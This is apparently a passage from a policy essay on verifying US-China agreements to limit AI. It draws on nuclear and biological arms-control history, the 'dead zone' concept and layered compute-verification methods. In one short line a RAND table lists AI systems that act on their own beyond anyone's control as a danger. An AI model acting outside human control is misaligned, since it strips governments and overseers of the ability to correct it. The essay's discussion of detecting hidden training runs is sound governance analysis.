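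The panel can't restrict anyone, but it could be useful to Washington and Beijing. A government is more likely to accept bad news about its own AI from an international group of scientists than from its rival's scientists. The American vote makes it harder to get Washington to accept such news, because a president who calls the panel an overreach has a reason to ignore its findings.

The United States and China have moved away from common statements on military AI. About 60 countries, including both, endorsed a call for responsible military use at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both stayed out. None of these documents was binding, so fear of legal penalties did not keep the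 two governments from signing.

The UN votes show a similar pattern. In late 2025 more than 150 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Both also opposed a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, although American presidents have twice agreed with Xi that humans should stay in charge. The United States seems to object to the UN as a forum more than to the principle, so the UN would probably become involved in any agreement on AI limits late or not at all.

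### What earlier agreements asked for

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 shows how two governments can want roughly the same thing but fail to agree on the order of the steps. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international authority that would own or control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. It would punish countries that broke the rules, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk, and Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards has the same flaw from the Chinese point of view.

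In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. They had spent years trying to ban all tests, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year on each country's territory and the Soviet Union offered three at most. Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water were visible from outside, so the treaty of 5 August banned those. It reduced fallout, which both populations feared, but the arms race continued through underground testing.

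The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin admitted to in 1992. Negotiators later spent more than six years on an inspection system. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies.

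Even good inspections can't make a government want to keep an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had good inspections, with up to 18 on-site visits allowed each year. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor (Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

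All of these cases concern weapons that governments built or paid for, and AI differs from them in ways that mostly make agreement harder. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare and difficult to make, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them easily. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but a training run that produces a dangerous model looks much like one that produces a better chatbot. Private companies own most frontier AI and depend on it for revenue, and other businesses, such as airlines and law firms, may come to rely on it as they never relied on nuclear weapons.

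AI limits also go out of date faster than a limit of 1,550 warheads, because algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty signed in 2027 caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and each year better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability. By 2030, a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power in 2027. Negotiators would have to halve the cap every year to keep the same limit on capability, and a government could refuse each time.

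Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium. They are scarce physical objects that a few factories make, and a large project needs tens of thousands of them, so most serious proposals for checking an agreement start with chips.

### The dead zone

Arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the biological treaty ran into so much trouble and why AI agreements might too. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the wider economy.

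Inspectors can check compliance from a distance if a technology's military and civilian uses look different. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, for example, and few silos have a civilian purpose. If the uses look the same, inspectors have to get much closer. States can tolerate this when the technology sits in a few isolated places, but not when the same equipment runs banks, hospitals and command posts, because an inspector close enough to catch cheating will also learn a great deal unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of lookalike uses and deep integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

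Some invented numbers show how a dead zone arises. Suppose secret cheating would gain a government 30 and getting caught would cost it 20. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above 60 percent. Suppose also that an agreement both sides kept would be worth 25 to each of them, and that they can choose among three kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of the secrets it exposes |
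|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 20% | 2 |
| Counting chips inside data centres | 50% | 10 |
| Examining the code and the models | 90% | 40 |

Only the last would deter cheating, but its burden on each government outweighs the benefit of the agreement. So they can't make a deal, even though both would be better off if everybody complied.

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help an army break into someone else's, and the weights are the same in both cases. To verify an agreement, an inspector would therefore have to see how people used the model, which is what an intelligence agency most wants to hide.

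Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of states and firms as a solution. Oil producers form cartels to limit supply because they profit from scarcity. The few governments and companies that can build the most advanced AI could likewise agree to limit who else gets it. They would have a selfish reason to enforce the limit, which participants in an ordinary arms treaty often lack, and companies would join the agreement themselves instead of waiting for regulators to tell them about it.

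Members of an AI cartel led by the United States and China would be tempted to cheat. In an ordinary cartel, each producer gains by selling a little more than its share. In AI, a member might cheat by building a better model than the agreement allows. Cartels also break down when outsiders can supply the market. Several of China's best laboratories give their models away, so China would have to restrain companies whose openness has won it friends abroad. Countries outside the cartel, such as India or Brazil, might reasonably object to two rivals and their companies deciding what everyone else may have. The cartel would work better for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists than for slowing its members' own AI development, and the first goal is also easier to defend in public.

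### Checking an agreement without giving up secrets

A dead zone can shrink if inspectors find ways to learn less. In the example above, if new equipment cut the cost of examining models from 40 to 10, and still caught nine cheats in ten, the agreement would be worth having again. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that states could check many kinds of AI agreement, some of them fairly soon and others only after heavy investment. A RAND working paper from the same year, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identifies six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. Adding the older tools of satellites and site visits gives a rough set of layers:

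| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales | Where the large data centres are | Available now, but weak against small or disguised sites |
| Visits to declared sites | How many chips are there | Possible now if governments allow it |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether many chips are working on one large job | Needs equipment that resists tampering |
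| Repeating samples of past work | Whether the chips did what their owner reported | Needs trials on frontier-sized projects |
| Security features inside chips | Which chips ran, where and for how long | Not yet safe against a state that can take chips apart |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false reports | Needs little technology but a great deal of protection |

The outer layers work because large AI projects are physically big. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes. It also needs cooling, power lines and chips, which have to be manufactured and delivered. Hiding such a site from satellites would be difficult, though a government could disguise it as an ordinary commercial data centre.

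The harder task is to find out what the chips are doing without seeing the model. In one method, the developer saves coded fingerprints of its work at regular intervals during training. Nobody can reconstruct the model from a fingerprint, but if the developer later changes its account of the work, the fingerprints won't match. Inspectors then pick stretches of the work at random, and a secure computer that both sides trust repeats them and reports only whether the results agree. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the record, 60 random checks would catch it about 95 percent of the time.

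This method doesn't cover chips the developer never declared, so it has to be used alongside the others. If each of the six layers has only a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project, and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 95 percent. But a government good enough to fool satellites would probably also screen its staff for likely whistleblowers, so the true figure would be lower. Whistleblowers are also more likely in a country with a free press, and American officials would worry that they were revealing more than they learned.

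Building the equipment is partly a political problem. Chinese and American officials won't connect a device made by the other country to their best data centre. The two countries would have to design the devices together, or let each other take samples apart. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar problem. They developed instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon part inside. The engineers made good progress, but the governments never used the system.

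Some promises could not be checked even with perfect equipment. A commander could keep a human in the loop during an inspection and remove the human with a software setting an hour later. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI therefore resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, which also had no inspectors. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Any army that does so will find that the human is the slowest part of the system. The understanding will last if commanders on both sides distrust their own machines enough to want a person in charge.

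### Where American and Chinese interests meet

The difficulty of checking an agreement matters less when neither side wants to cheat. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, sorted the dangers of AGI for RAND into five groups, and a later RAND study used them to examine American and Chinese incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation. The groups are useful for seeing where an agreement would have to overcome temptation:

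| Problem | Where interests meet | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists could attack either country | Limits on free downloads would cost Chinese companies more |
| AI systems that act on their own | Neither gains from a system nobody controls | Each would like the other to slow down first |
| Instability during the race | Neither wants a war by mistake | Both want to keep their military plans secret |
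| Shifts in economic and military power | Both want to avoid sudden disruption | Each wants the larger share |
| "Wonder weapons" that bring a sudden advantage | Neither wants the other to have one | Both would like one |

Terrorism is the most promising subject for an agreement. The two governments could compare methods of testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen, and agree that no company should release the weights of a model that does. China might ask for something in return, since its companies rely more on open release. A good test for biological weapons contains clues about which knowledge is most dangerous, so the two sides could share general methods and results but keep the questions private.

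Agreements on accidents with autonomous agents are nearly as promising, as long as they cover warnings and precautions. Agreeing on whether to build more capable agents at all is much harder. A halt to superintelligence would require restraint in the areas covered by the second, fourth and fifth rows of the table at once, and each government would be most tempted to cheat on the fifth.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in China's position won't accept a freeze that leaves it second, and the leader won't accept one that lets its rival catch up. McGuire still sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the dangers.

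His estimate could be right for 2026 and wrong for 2028. The superpowers were able to conclude the test ban less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis partly because scientists and diplomats had been working on the details since 1958. Even someone who expects no limit on AI until a frightening accident has good reason to develop inspection equipment beforehand. Without it, two alarmed governments might sign a ban without inspectors, like the Biological Weapons Convention, because no other kind would be ready.

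### What success would look like by 2028

Written commitments would be the easiest signs of progress to check, though another joint statement that humans must control AI would add very little. The two governments could publish a shared definition of an AI incident and a deadline for reporting one, say 24 hours after a company or agency discovers it. They could also put the understanding on military AI into a text that means the same in English and Chinese, and specify whether it covers single strikes or only major operations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural place to do either.

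Seeing the two sides carry out an agreement would be better evidence that it works than the written text. They could run drills in which American engineers report an invented accident and time how long the right person in Beijing takes to understand it. A real warning would be even more convincing, particularly about an embarrassing failure that the other government hadn't noticed. So would a call that got through while the two countries were quarrelling about Taiwan or chips.

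For limits on development, the two countries could realistically test the inspection equipment within two years. They could connect a few hundred older chips in a neutral country such as Singapore or Switzerland, where one team would try to hide a forbidden training run and the other would try to find it. Both countries would learn whether the methods work against a determined opponent, without exposing their best models. If the inspectors failed, negotiators would know not to build a treaty on these methods, but if they succeeded, governments could no longer reject every limit as impossible to check.
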